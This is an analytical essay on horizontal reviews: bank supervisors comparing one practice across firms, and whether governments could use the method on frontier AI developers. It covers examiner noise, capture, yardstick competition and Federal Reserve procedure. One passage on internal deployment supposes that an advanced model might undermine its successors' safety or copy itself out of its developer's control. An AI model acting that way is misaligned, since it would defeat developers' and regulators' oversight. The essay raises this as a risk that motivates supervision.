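# Comparing safety practices across frontier AI developers through horizontal reviews

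## What a horizontal review is

In a horizontal review, a supervisor examines the same practice at two or more firms and designs the review so that the results can be compared. The method comes from banking. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the European Central Bank (ECB) have both used it to find out which of the banks they supervise handle a given risk badly and what handling it well looks like. Some writers on AI governance would like governments to try something similar with the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how supervision works and how those companies currently manage safety.

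### What supervisors do

Governments oversee most industries by writing rules and inspecting firms to check that they comply. Bank supervision includes this but goes well beyond it. *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026), a lecture by the head of the UK's prudential regulator (the body responsible for the soundness of banks), distinguishes bank supervisors from inspectors of factories or restaurants. Supervisors watch a large bank more or less continuously. They read its business plans and risk reports, question its executives, and in some countries work on its premises. Legislatures have also given them the power to demand information, fine a bank, remove its managers or revoke its licence, and supervisors choose among these largely by their own judgement.

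In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces supervision to robust powers to gather a firm's private information and discretion over how to act on it. The supervisor need not suspect wrongdoing before asking to see a document or interview an employee, and may respond with anything from informal advice to delaying a product launch.

A rule-writer decides in advance what every firm must do. An outside auditor sees private information, but usually only what the engagement covers, and the auditor's power tends to end with the report. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a set of recommendations on regulating advanced AI, recommends that regulators oversee developers closely, perhaps with some working in the developers' offices, while independent third parties test models for dangerous capabilities and verify developers' main claims. This division matters for comparing companies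 because a supervisor with authority over all of them can require each to answer the same questions, while an auditor hired by one company has no such power over its competitors.

Supervisors generally leave a firm to manage its own risks. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how the banking and nuclear models might transfer to AI, they mostly ask whether the firm's process for finding and controlling those risks is adequate. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the firm's account is misleading. At an AI company, supervisors would start with how the company decides that a model is safe, and would repeat one of its safety tests only if the result looked surprising.

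Woods thinks this arrangement carries an unusually high risk of capture, in which supervisors come to see things as the firm does, because the two sides work so closely and partly want the same thing. Wills adds that supervisors can use their discretion arbitrarily, that firms may not know how to comply, and that whoever holds a company's secrets becomes a target for attackers. A horizontal review increases that last risk, because a supervisor who has compared security at five AI companies holds a description of the weak points of all five.

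### One firm or five

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) governs the supervision of the largest US banks. It defines a "Horizontal" as a review of more than one firm, while "Examination" now means a review of only one.

Suppose a government examiner wants to know who has access to a company's model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies these files has, in effect, taken the model. At one company, the examiner obtains the access list, interviews the security staff, and learns that 80 employees can copy the files and that each copy needs a colleague's approval. With time, the examiner can also find out why each of the 80 has access. But unless a rule sets a number, the examiner has little besides the company's own explanation to judge whether 80 is a lot.

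Suppose the examiner asks five companies. At four of them, between 50 and 90 people can copy the weights, and at the fifth, 700 can. The fifth may have a good reason for giving so many people access, but the examiner now knows to ask for it. Three of the five require a colleague's approval. Because those three already work under that rule, the other two will find it harder to call it impractical. If none of the five can reconstruct who copied the files last month, the examiner has found an industry-wide weakness, which five examiners working separately might each have recorded as one company's lapse.

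The answers are comparable only if every company answers the same question. One company might count the people who can download the files, and another everybody who can run the model through an internal tool. One might answer from its written policy and another from its access logs. So the examiners have to settle beforehand what "reach" means, which date they are asking about and what evidence they will accept. They also have to choose firms that are alike enough to compare. In testimony to the US Senate, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described horizontal examinations as coordinated reviews of a specific activity, business line or risk practice "across a group of peer institutions" (Williams, 2009, *Financial Regulation*).

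A horizontal review produces a range of practice, which describes how firms handle the same task, from weakest to strongest. This differs from a supervisory expectation, which is the standard a supervisor has said firms should meet. The firms in a range may all meet that standard or all fall short of it.

Single-firm examinations are still useful. The Federal Reserve generally prefers them when supervisors already know what they expect of firms and how practices vary across the industry, when the inquiry needs deep knowledge of one firm, or when there is no time to organise a larger review. If someone were stealing weights from one of the five companies today, a government would want to send examiners there immediately, before comparing it with the other four.

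The ECB and some other supervisors call a review of one theme across many firms a thematic review. In one such review, the ECB and national authorities examined governance at a sample of more than 200 smaller banks in 21 countries, according to *Governance within smaller banks*, a summary by the law firm Allen & Overy. The ECB (2025) also uses "horizontal" for teams that work across banks and "vertical" for the supervisors of individual banks.

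### Where the method came from

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors often studied banks one at a time and so tended to miss the risks common to all of them. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2010) contrasted explicit comparison of firms with a focus on one firm at a time, "as was often the practice in the past". Supervisors did run some horizontal examinations before the crisis, and found something important in at least one of them.

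In 2006 the Federal Reserve compared how several large, complex banks did their stress testing, which estimates what a bank would lose if conditions turned bad. Williams reported that none of the banks had a programme covering all its major financial risks together, and none tested a scenario severe enough to make it insolvent. Senior managers were confident in their methods and thought the worst cases implausible. Officials raised the findings with the banks' chief risk officers shortly before the crisis, but told Williams's office that the review had mainly been for the regulator's own understanding, since there was no established best practice or supervisory guidance at the time. They also thought banks would have resisted harsher tests. Williams's office had examined files from a limited number of institutions and warned against generalising from them. Even so, the episode complicates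 the short history of horizontal reviews, because the supervisors had looked across firms and seen a common weakness. They lacked the habit of asking what such a weakness meant for the financial system as a whole, and the willingness to press the banks about it.

The method made its reputation in early 2009, during the financial crisis, when US supervisors applied the same adverse economic scenario to 19 banking groups that held about two-thirds of the country's banking assets. They estimated that the groups could lose about $600 billion over two years, and concluded that ten of them needed to raise a combined $75 billion in additional common equity. Bernanke (2009), in *Financial Regulation and Supervision after the Crisis*, credited the common scenario with "highlighting the relative strengths and weaknesses among" the banks and promised more frequent and broader horizontal examinations.

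Comparison was only part of why the 2009 exercise succeeded. The banks had six months to raise the money, the government was ready to supply capital if private investors would not, and the supervisors published each bank's result, which Bernanke thought was an important reason the exercise restored confidence. The 2006 review had none of these features.

In 2010 the Federal Reserve set up a programme for the banks that pose the greatest risk to US financial stability (eight as of January 2024). It based the programme on both firm-specific and horizontal examinations, but now runs horizontal ones only as an exception.

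### The companies in question

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* estimates that three to six US companies are at the frontier. That is fewer than the number of banks in the Federal Reserve's programme, so a review could plausibly cover them all.

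Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) traces the practice to the policy Anthropic issued in September 2023 and objects that developers both write and enforce their own frameworks. To learn whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, developers run model evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon.

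Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks will probably arise here, especially when companies use their most advanced models for AI research. Such a model might undermine the safety of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control, or someone might steal it before the public knew it existed. Yet developers concentrate their safety evaluations around the release of new models. The forecast about future risks is open to doubt, but outsiders can hardly observe internal deployment, and Wills also lists detecting non-public deployments among the things only supervisors could do.

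How well the analogy with banks holds depends partly on where the danger from AI arises. Woods explains that banks are supervised because they hold the public's money, which gives the public an interest in the health of the company itself and the state a reason to examine its inner workings. An AI developer is not quite like this, since it could go bankrupt without endangering anyone. If only released models were dangerous, testing them might be enough, much as a food inspector tests food. The case for looking inside the company is much stronger if models can do harm before anybody outside has seen them, or if poor security lets someone steal them.

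Frontier AI also differs from banking and nuclear power in having no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Banks have widely accepted measures of risk, such as estimates of how much a portfolio might lose over a given period, and nuclear plants have estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged. An examiner of AI developers would have to compare their practices instead of ranking them by a safety score. These practices include who can access the model weights, which tests the company runs before staff start using a new model, and who can stop a deployment.

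### Two claims

The case for reviewing AI developers side by side rests on two claims, and each could be true without the other.

A horizontal review exposes laggards, which may be firms whose practice falls well below that of their peers or firms that fall below the supervisory expectation. These are not always the same firms. In the 2006 review of stress testing, every bank lacked a full programme, so a supervisor looking only for the worst of the group would have found nothing to correct. According to GRC Report's *Federal Reserve Outlines Major Shift in Supervisory Operating Principles*, the Federal Reserve will now judge banks in any horizontal reviews it runs against the supervisory expectation, not the best practice in the peer group. The results for the 19 banks reviewed in 2009 were published, but under the current policy the participating banks receive the comparison in confidence,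 so the supervisor may know of a laggard that customers and investors cannot identify.

The second claim is that side-by-side review spreads good practice. Wills expects this to be one of the first benefits of supervising AI developers, with supervisors carrying safety practices from one company to another and so improving the weakest companies' practices. Banking offers at least two ways to do this. Federal Reserve officials told Williams's office that examiners generally let banks know how they compared with their peers, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then oversaw savings institutions, used a cross-firm review of unconventional mortgages to write further guidance. Both methods give firms information, but it is harder to establish whether the weaker firms then change, and whether they would have changed anyway.

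No public authority appears to have put frontier developers through a full compulsory review of this kind, though one could have happened unannounced, since bank supervisors keep so much confidential. The evidence on both claims therefore comes mainly from banks and from comparisons of AI developers by people who could not compel them to answer.

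## What comparing firms can and cannot show

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should supervise an industry only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI developers meet these conditions. A legislature might forbid companies to train models above a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports on each company's activities, safety measures and test results. They would first spread good practice to raise minimum standards, and later delay releases or revoke licences if they found serious risks.

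This order suits a field in which, as Wills accepts, many of the worst risks are still speculative. But it requires supervisors to recognise good practice, and comparing companies gives them only part of what they need to do so.

In an essay on how banking and nuclear supervision might transfer to AI, Michael Bennett argues that watching a firm closely all year is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very damaging and the firms are few. The United States does it for 54 nuclear power plants, so a handful of frontier developers should be manageable. Bennett warns that the number of developers could grow if capabilities become cheap to reproduce. Bennett also thinks that the lack of an agreed measure of AI safety strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules. That seems right, but the same lack makes a horizontal review harder.

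Horizontal reviews also have to compare whole companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A horizontal review fits more easily into such a law, because who can copy the weights or stop a deployment depends on the company, not on any one of its models.

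### Telling a weak firm from a hard test

Suppose examiners give each company's security a score out of 100. A simple model of the score is

y = θ + q + e

where q is the quality of the firm's practice, θ (theta) is the effect of how strict the test is, and e is examiner error, which differs from firm to firm and averages zero. A strict test has a low θ and pulls every firm's score down by the same amount.

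An examiner who visits one firm and records a 48 cannot tell a poor firm from a severe test. A quality of 48 and a θ of zero would produce that score, and so would a quality of 70 and a θ of −22. Spending longer at the firm makes e smaller but leaves this problem where it was. With two firms, the examiner can subtract one score from the other:

y₁ − y₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The strictness of the test has dropped out, and what remains is the difference in quality plus some error.

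In an invented example, one team examines five firms and scores them 72, 70, 69, 71 and 48. The last firm is 22.5 points below the average of the other four. If examiner error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of that gap is 5 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 5.6, where the 1 comes from error in the last firm's score and the 1/4 from error in the average of the other four. The gap is therefore about 4 standard errors, far more than examiner error would plausibly produce.

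Suppose a different team visits each firm, and the teams' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 8. Each firm now has its own θ, so strictness no longer cancels. The standard deviation of a single score rises to √(5² + 8²), about 9.4, and the standard error of the gap rises to about 10.5. The same 22.5-point gap is now about 2.1 standard errors. Even that overstates the evidence, because the examiners singled out the fifth firm after seeing the scores. If all five firms were equally good and the errors followed a normal distribution, at least one firm would fall that far below the others in about one review in twelve. With a single team, this would happen in about one review in 7,000. The Federal Reserve allows both designs. It calls the single-team design a common team, and the design in which different examiners pursue the same objectives a common scope.

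Adding firms reduces the standard error only slightly, because the error in the suspect firm's own score remains. The single team's standard error is 5.6 with five firms and 6.1 with three, and it would still be slightly above 5 with fifty. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes it only slightly harder to find one that is far behind.

The 8 is made up, but examiners of real banks do differ in strictness. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) used confidential ratings of US banks, which run from 1 (best) to 5. They limited their main tests to banks that rotate among examiners, so that no examiner in a given state and period should systematically draw the worse ones. They estimated by simulation that a healthy bank that would get a 2 if examiners used no discretion has a 4.2 per cent chance, at each examination, of getting an unsatisfactory 3 or worse because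 of who examined it. For comparison, banks with a 2 move to a 3 for any reason 6.7 per cent of the time. Leniency is about as common, since 5 per cent of the banks that deserved a 2 got a 1. The sample leaves out the largest banks, which are the closest counterpart to frontier developers, because they do not rotate among examiners.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, found that earlier ratings, financial characteristics and market data explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings of US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023, so the ratings are not mostly a matter of luck. Some of the remaining variation probably reflects private information rather than noise, because ratings departed further from what those factors predicted when examiners had better access to such information. Examiners of AI developers would have no long record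 of earlier ratings, and no measure like a capital ratio to keep their judgements consistent, so their strictness could easily vary more than that of bank examiners.

Examiners can also differ in how they weight issues, which y = θ + q + e leaves out. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the same study, reports that examiners disagree about how much each issue should count even when they agree on the issues themselves, and that management quality alone carries nearly half the weight. Such disagreement can reverse a ranking. Suppose firm A scores 80 on controlling access to its weights and 50 on logging who used them, while firm B scores 60 and 75. An examiner who gives access 70 per cent of the weight puts A ahead, 71 to 64.5. One who gives it 30 per cent puts B ahead, 70.5 to 59. A single team would treat both firms alike, but the order would still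 depend on that team's opinion of what matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that moderate limits on how examiners weight the subjective issues made ratings more accurate and reduced disagreement. For AI developers, it might be wiser still to compare access and logging separately, and not to combine the scores until somebody can defend the weights.

### When every firm is inadequate

A comparison can show the differences between firms but not the level of quality they share. If the quality of each of the five firms fell by 30 points, their scores would be 42, 40, 39, 41 and 18. Every gap would stay the same, and the last firm would still be 22.5 points below the average of the others. Examiners might not notice the drop, because a more lenient test could bring the scores back to 72, 70, 69, 71 and 48. Five developers that score within three points of one another could therefore all be excellent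 or all be very poor, and adding more firms or using more careful examiners would not show which.

To judge how good firms' practices are in absolute terms, supervisors need a benchmark from outside the group. This could be a supervisory expectation, if they have grounds for it besides what firms already do, or a test whose result is meaningful without comparison. For example, if a government hired a team to try to steal each developer's model weights and the team succeeded every time, the result would show a problem without any ranking. Similarly, the 2006 finding about banks' stress tests would have been just as worrying if it had concerned only one bank.

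Frontier AI has few such outside standards, so supervisors may be tempted to use the range of practice as the standard instead. They would then bring the firm with 18 up to about 40 and stop there, even though the other firms in the model are inadequate too. Raising the weakest firm could still be worth doing, but it falls far short of showing that the developers are safe.

### Capture by one firm and by an industry

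Woods worries about supervisors' closeness to the firms they supervise, and Bennett names a second cause of capture, the hope of a well-paid job at the firm. The remedies Wills lists include moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a firm they supervised, giving several agencies overlapping duties, and performing more horizontal examinations.

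A horizontal review works against both supervisory capture and pressure for leniency when they come from one firm. If one firm's supervisors are captured, that raises only its own score, by a few points. A team that visits all five firms has less time to grow attached to any of them, and it would have to explain why it accepted an excuse at one firm that it rejected at another. A firm also has less reason to press for leniency when every firm must answer the same question, because its effort to win a generous reading would help its competitors too.

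Some evidence suggests that this sort of leniency exists and matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) compared state and federal supervision of US banks and found more bank failures in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Capture by local industry and differences in supervisory staff explained part of the variation. However, the study compared supervisors rather than firms, and this comparison would not have been possible within a single agency that was lenient with every firm.

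The argument does not hold if the whole industry has captured the supervisor, because every firm then gets the extra points, which become part of θ and cancel. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, addresses this wider kind of capture, in which an industry co-opts regulation to serve private over public welfare. It describes AI companies as already having extensive influence over US policy discussions. Industry-wide capture may well be the more likely form, since there are only a few developers and they all hire from the same small pool of experts as the supervisor. Several of Wills's other remedies would do more to address it, particularly the wait before changing jobs and the use of more than one agency.

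Horizontal reviewers, who visit each firm with a common list of questions, also know less about it than a dedicated team would and depend more on what the firm decides to show them. This drawback is easy to overlook in the argument about capture. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people who each worked on a single large bank. Bennett values such teams because they learn how a firm is built, what its culture is like and whom to ask. Firms can also prepare more easily for a horizontal review. Bennett's case for continuous supervision rests partly on the tendency of firms to game structured and predictable reporting, and a review that asks five companies the same questions on the same date is structured and predictable. The remedy is probably to keep a few supervisors at each firm who can check whether its answers to the reviewers match what happens there the rest of the year.

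### Judging each firm by its peers

A regulator can use comparison to reward and punish firms as well as to learn about them. Economists call this yardstick competition. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) observed that a regulated monopoly typically has little incentive to reduce its costs. If the regulator lets a water company charge whatever covers its costs, the company gains nothing from becoming more efficient. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the costs of identical firms instead. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) describes the simplest version, with two firms, in which neither may charge more than the other's cost of production. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the saving because its own price limit does not change. In equilibrium, both firms reduce costs to the socially best level without the regulator having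 to work out what that level is.

Judging each firm against its peers is attractive for AI because supervisors do not know how good security could be at a reasonable price. For safety, this would work only if the supervisor attached a reward or penalty to a firm's position, such as lighter oversight for firms above the average of their peers or a delayed release for those well below it. A monopoly makes more money when it lowers its costs, but a developer that doubles its spending on security mostly loses money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. With a reward or penalty in place, each firm could gain by doing better than the rest, even if all of them were inadequate.

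Firms can defeat the scheme by agreeing, perhaps tacitly, not to compete. Potters and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, where participants chose costs for imaginary firms and gained some private benefit from higher costs. When each firm's price limit was the other's cost, each firm earned 144 by competing and 400 by colluding, while a firm that broke the arrangement could earn 544 for one round. When both firms faced a single limit equal to their average cost, the figures were 353, 400 and 441. The first scheme is better in theory, but it gives firms much more to gain from collusion. Participants colluded more under it, enough to make total welfare lower than under the second scheme, despite the second's weaker incentives to cut costs.

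Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, reached a different conclusion. In their experiments, which included firms of unequal size, basing a firm's price on the costs of the others gave consumers the lowest prices, even after allowing for collusion. Together, the two results leave unsettled how much a supervisor should worry about collusion. The 2015 findings are clearer on a design that judges every firm by the most efficient one. The leader then has no incentive to improve further, and collusion is easier to sustain than under any of the other three designs compared. This design also produced the highest prices in the laboratory. A supervisor who told every developer to match the one with the best security would create a similar arrangement, because the leader would know that relaxing its own security lowered the standard for all.

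Developers could collude without communicating. Five companies could each put off an expensive control over internal deployment, knowing that so long as none of them adopts it, the supervisor has no example to hold up to the others. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) offers a partial solution. In its model of two identical firms that interact repeatedly, collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. Wills expects supervision to work somewhat like this anyway, since companies know that being forthcoming can earn them lighter oversight. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) predicted from theory that differences in firm size would hinder collusion, and that adding more firms of equal size might make it easier. It is therefore not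 obvious that having few AI developers makes collusion more likely, as it would in an ordinary cartel.

But differences between firms that make collusion harder also make the comparison less fair. Shleifer's basic scheme needs identical firms, though it extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Shleifer's example was Medicare, the US public health insurer, which pays hospitals according to groups of related diagnoses, so that a hospital with sicker patients does not look wasteful. Medicare can estimate what a diagnosis should cost from a great many hospitals, whereas a supervisor of five developers has only five scores. One developer may sell access to its models through other firms' data centres, another may publish its weights, and a third may have ten times the staff. Each adjustment that the supervisor estimates from the scores uses up some of the few comparisons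 available. With five scores and four adjustments, the adjustments can account for every gap, and a laggard could explain away any result. The small number of firms is a serious problem for these adjustments, although it hardly affected the search for one very low score among firms that were otherwise alike.

Comparisons are less likely to mislead if supervisors choose practices that should not vary much with a company's business. For example, a developer with more customers may reasonably have more people running its models, but there is less reason for it to be worse at finding out who copied the weights.

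### Spreading good practice and copying mistakes

Suppose the supervisor identifies the best practice among the five companies and the other four adopt it. The minimum standard rises, as Wills hopes, but all five companies now share any flaws in that practice.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, as another invented example shows. Suppose five companies each protect their weights by a different method, and each method has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is about 41 per cent, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If they all switch to a single method that has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and it fails either at all five companies or at none, both chances become 5 per cent. If a thief could do most of the possible harm with one frontier model, copying is worthwhile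 here because it makes any loss far less likely, even though it makes a total loss far more likely.

In evaluations, by contrast, it is useful for companies to use different methods. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each tests for a dangerous capability with a method that misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the methods are independent and the companies share warnings, all five will miss the capability only once in 100,000 cases, compared with one in ten if they all use the same test. Real methods would be less independent because the companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so the benefit of variety would be smaller. A supervisor still has more reason to spread a good method of controlling access to weights than to spread a single test for dangerous capabilities.

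Defenders of shared practice can reply that supervisors need not make it compulsory. Wills values supervision partly because officials can start with informal guidance and change their approach as they learn, which should make their mistakes easier to undo than mistakes written into a rule. Supervisors can also tell companies what went wrong at one of their peers without saying how to prevent it. A horizontal review is also one of the few ways to discover that every company already relies on the same test.

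These replies are reasonable, but they assume that companies act somewhat independently. A firm has reason to adopt the method its supervisor has praised, because it won't be criticized if that method fails but would take the blame alone if a different one did. Firms also have less reason to invent a better method if the supervisor will promptly share it with competitors and then judge the inventor against them. Once firms have become alike, later reviews will find smaller gaps, and supervisors may mistake the similarity for evidence that the firms' practices are sound when they have only copied the same thing. Supervisors could guard against this by requiring each developer to run at least one evaluation of its own design alongside the common ones, and accepting that nobody could compare the results.

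## How the Federal Reserve runs horizontal reviews and why it now runs fewer

The organiser of a horizontal review has to decide which examiners visit which firm, who checks that they judge firms consistently, and what each firm may learn about the others. The Federal Reserve's internal manuals describe how it handles these decisions, and it has released redacted versions of them since December 2025. The most detailed is the April 2025 operating manual for the programme that covers the eight banks most important to US financial stability. Horizontal reviews were still routine then, but six months later the Federal Reserve told its staff to stop running them without special permission.

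### Choosing the topic and the team

A dedicated team follows each of the eight banks all year and handles communication with it. Separate groups of specialists cover capital, liquidity, governance and controls, planning for a bank's failure, and general monitoring across the banks. Every horizontal review must have one of these groups as its sponsor.

Officials plan the year's work for all eight banks at once. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, a public guide that uses the programme's former name, says this is meant to capture the risks the banks face together as well as individually. The groups submit their proposals to a committee of senior officials, whose chair approves a single plan, so someone is responsible for considering what the banks have in common.

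Some reviews are compulsory. For the rest, staff may choose a topic because one of the teams is worried about it, because an enforcement action, an incident or another regulator has drawn attention to it, or because nobody has looked at it recently. The last reason allows examiners to visit several banks without suspecting a problem at any of them. Such visits are a good way to find unknown problems, but banks resent them.

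The sponsor then chooses a common team, a common scope or a hybrid of the two. The manual recommends considering a common team when the aim is to establish a range of practice, such as when an activity is new or supervisors know little about it. Nobody yet knows what a good answer looks like in such cases, so it helps if the same people hear all the answers. With a common scope, the banks' dedicated teams usually do the work. A hybrid might send the same two specialists to every bank to work alongside its dedicated team. In all three designs, each bank has its own lead examiner, and the manual advises using both specialists and members of the bank's dedicated team.

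Examiners may adapt the scope to a bank, perhaps because earlier work has covered part of it. They may also visit all the banks in the same weeks or spread the visits over a longer period. Adapting the scope and spreading out the visits save effort but weaken the comparison. If examiners skip a question at one bank, their picture of the range of practice is incomplete. A bank they visit in October has had four months longer to improve than one they visited in June.

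### One review from start to finish

Suppose the governance specialists want to compare how six of the banks control which employees can release large payments. Examiners will start four weeks of fieldwork on 1 June. The topic, start date and fieldwork's length are invented, but the other intervals come from the manual, which counts in calendar days.

The lead examiner starts drafting a scope memo in March or early April. The memo explains why the review is worth doing, which banks it covers, what questions each examiner must answer and how examiners will choose the transactions they test. It also lists related findings that a bank has not yet fixed, to show where the new work overlaps with the old. Senior specialists discuss the memo at a meeting that the Federal Reserve calls a vetting. This must take place at least 50 days before the review starts, in this case by 12 April. Each bank's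 dedicated team can object that the dates clash with other work or that a question does not suit its bank. The lead examiner records any dissent, and a more senior official settles it. Examiners need approval and a written reason to add or drop an objective later.

The entry letters go out on 25 April, 37 days before the start. Each letter sets out what the review covers, who will conduct it, and which documents and meetings the examiners want. Banks usually deliver the documents a week before the start, so they get the 30 days to respond that the manual guarantees. Much of the comparison depends on these letters, because six banks that receive slightly different requests will send slightly different evidence. Under the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022), which covers reviews that also include banks from outside the programme, the lead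 examiners write one template for all the letters before anyone adapts them.

A month's notice also gives a bank time to choose and prepare documents that may show its policy at its best, so examiners use transaction testing as well. In this example, they would take actual payments and check who approved each one.

On 1 June the examiners meet each bank's managers, and over the following weeks they interview staff, test payments and ask for whatever is missing. They also meet with each other, typically every week, to share their findings. At the end of the fieldwork they meet each bank again to clear up facts and mention possible concerns, but they do not yet give their conclusions.

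Each examiner has 7 days, until 3 July, to draft a memo that grades every objective as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. The lead examiner can comment on the memo but cannot change its conclusions, and must record any disagreement elsewhere. The lead examiner's own draft is due on 17 July, 21 days after the fieldwork ends. A horizontal review has one such memo for each bank and another that covers all the banks together.

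The lead examiner keeps a log that tracks every proposed finding from the examiner who first wrote it to the final decision. A reviewer who disagrees with an earlier reviewer has to explain why. Without the log, a lenient manager could remove a finding at one bank while the same finding stood at another, and someone who read only the final letters couldn't tell.

The proposed findings then go to a second vetting meeting, where experienced supervisors from across the programme often compare similar issues at several banks, according to the Federal Reserve's guide. For example, they might notice that examiners found the same weak approval rule at two banks but proposed a finding at only one. Reviews under the 2022 manual typically have two such meetings, one about each bank and one about the whole review. A steering group of roughly five to ten officials hears the second. Its chairs seek a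 majority and decide themselves if there is none. An examiner who still disagrees can file a formal dissent or take the matter to an independent contact.

These meetings can correct some differences in strictness between teams, but only where the teams recorded comparable facts. If the examiners at one bank never asked who could override the payment system, nobody at the meeting will be able to tell that the bank's controls on overrides were weak.

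Each bank should receive its own letter within 60 days of the end of the fieldwork, by 25 August. A supervisory finding is either a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix in a reasonable time, or a "matter requiring immediate attention", which it must fix at once. The bank has 45 days to send a plan for fixing the findings, and the examiners have 30 days to reply. The process takes about four and a half months from the vetting of the scope to the letters, which is a long time for companies that may release several AI models a year.

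The letter does not have to tell a bank how it compares with the other five. Examiners may attach an appendix on the range of practice, but several officials at the Board of Governors have to review it first. The Federal Reserve can also write to every bank about a weakness it has seen at some of them. The manual's sample of such a letter, based on a 2022 assessment of liquidity at the largest banks, noted that some kinds of deposit could be moved much faster than before. In March 2023, a rush of withdrawals brought down Silicon Valley Bank, which was not in the programme, so a warning drawn from one group of firms may be just as relevant to firms outside it.

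### Topical studies

The Federal Reserve can also compare banks through a topical study, which produces no supervisory findings. Staff look into a practice at one or more banks to describe the range of practice, set a baseline, help write policy or decide whether an examination is worthwhile. If they find an urgent issue, they have to ask the programme's central office what to do. They may share the results widely within the Federal Reserve and with other agencies, but they need the committee chair's approval to share them with the banks' managers.

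A topical study can therefore show supervisors which bank is behind without the bank knowing. Supervisors have to follow the study with guidance or an examination to change what the bank does. Otherwise, a weakness can be known but there may be little pressure to fix it, as happened after the 2006 comparison of stress tests.

Still, a topical study by a common team would be a sensible way for supervisors of AI developers to begin. Supervisors who do not yet know what good practice looks like are poorly placed to issue findings. Managers may also speak more freely when their answers cannot lead directly to a finding, although they will know that a worrying answer could prompt an examination later.

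When staff ask two or more banks the same questions within 12 months, they generally have to get the committee chair's approval and register the request, unless they are asking for reports that the banks already produce for their own use. The rule presumably spares banks from answering the same questionnaire many times, but it also makes comparing banks slightly harder than studying one.

### The change of policy

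Horizontal reviews were a routine tool of the Federal Reserve until October 2025, when Mary Aiken and Julie Williams, the acting heads of its supervision division, sent staff a memo restricting them. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) directs the teams for large banks to stop conducting such reviews unless the deputy director of supervision finds that the benefits of a particular review outweigh its costs. The benefits may be to the safety of the banks under review or to the stability of the financial system. The memo put into effect priorities set by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) repeated the passage almost word for word in April 2026.

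Neither memo explains how to weigh the benefits against the costs. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, since they are largely the time of examiners and bank employees. The benefits of an exploratory review are much harder to estimate, because its purpose is to find things that supervisors do not know about. A deputy director who applies the test conscientiously will probably find it easier to approve a review of a known problem than a search for new ones.

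In the horizontal reviews that remain, examiners must judge banks against supervisory expectations rather than against their best peer. They must also give the banks the results in confidence, "including comparisons across the in-scope institutions". Under the 2025 manual, a description of the range of practice was an optional appendix that had to pass several reviews. The new policy makes horizontal reviews rarer, but it should make each one more informative for the banks that take part.

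The April 2026 memo also raised the threshold for supervisory findings. To issue one on safety grounds, staff must now conclude that a deficiency has significantly harmed the bank's financial condition or, if not corrected, would create a "significant probability of significant harm" to it. A horizontal review could therefore show that one bank is far behind its peers without producing a finding. Examiners can instead make a "supervisory observation", which does not bind the bank. They must usually make an observation rather than a finding if the bank identified the problem itself and promptly began a reasonable fix.

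A supervisor of AI developers could not simply copy this threshold, because a company's poor security might harm other people far more than its own finances. The supervisor could more easily copy the incentive to report problems. A developer that found a flaw in its access controls would have more reason to tell the supervisor if reporting usually spared it a formal finding, though the supervisor would still need to require a repair when the flaw was dangerous.

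### Best practice as a hidden requirement

Banks had complained that examiners could use horizontal reviews to search several banks' files without any particular concern in mind. They also complained that examiners who had seen the best bank's methods came to expect them of every bank, which turned one bank's voluntary choice into an unwritten rule.

The 2025 manual partly supports the first complaint, since it let examiners choose a topic just because nobody had looked at it recently. But the scope memo had to set out specific questions, and examiners needed approval to change the scope significantly. The reviews were sometimes exploratory, but a large part of their value comes from exploring.

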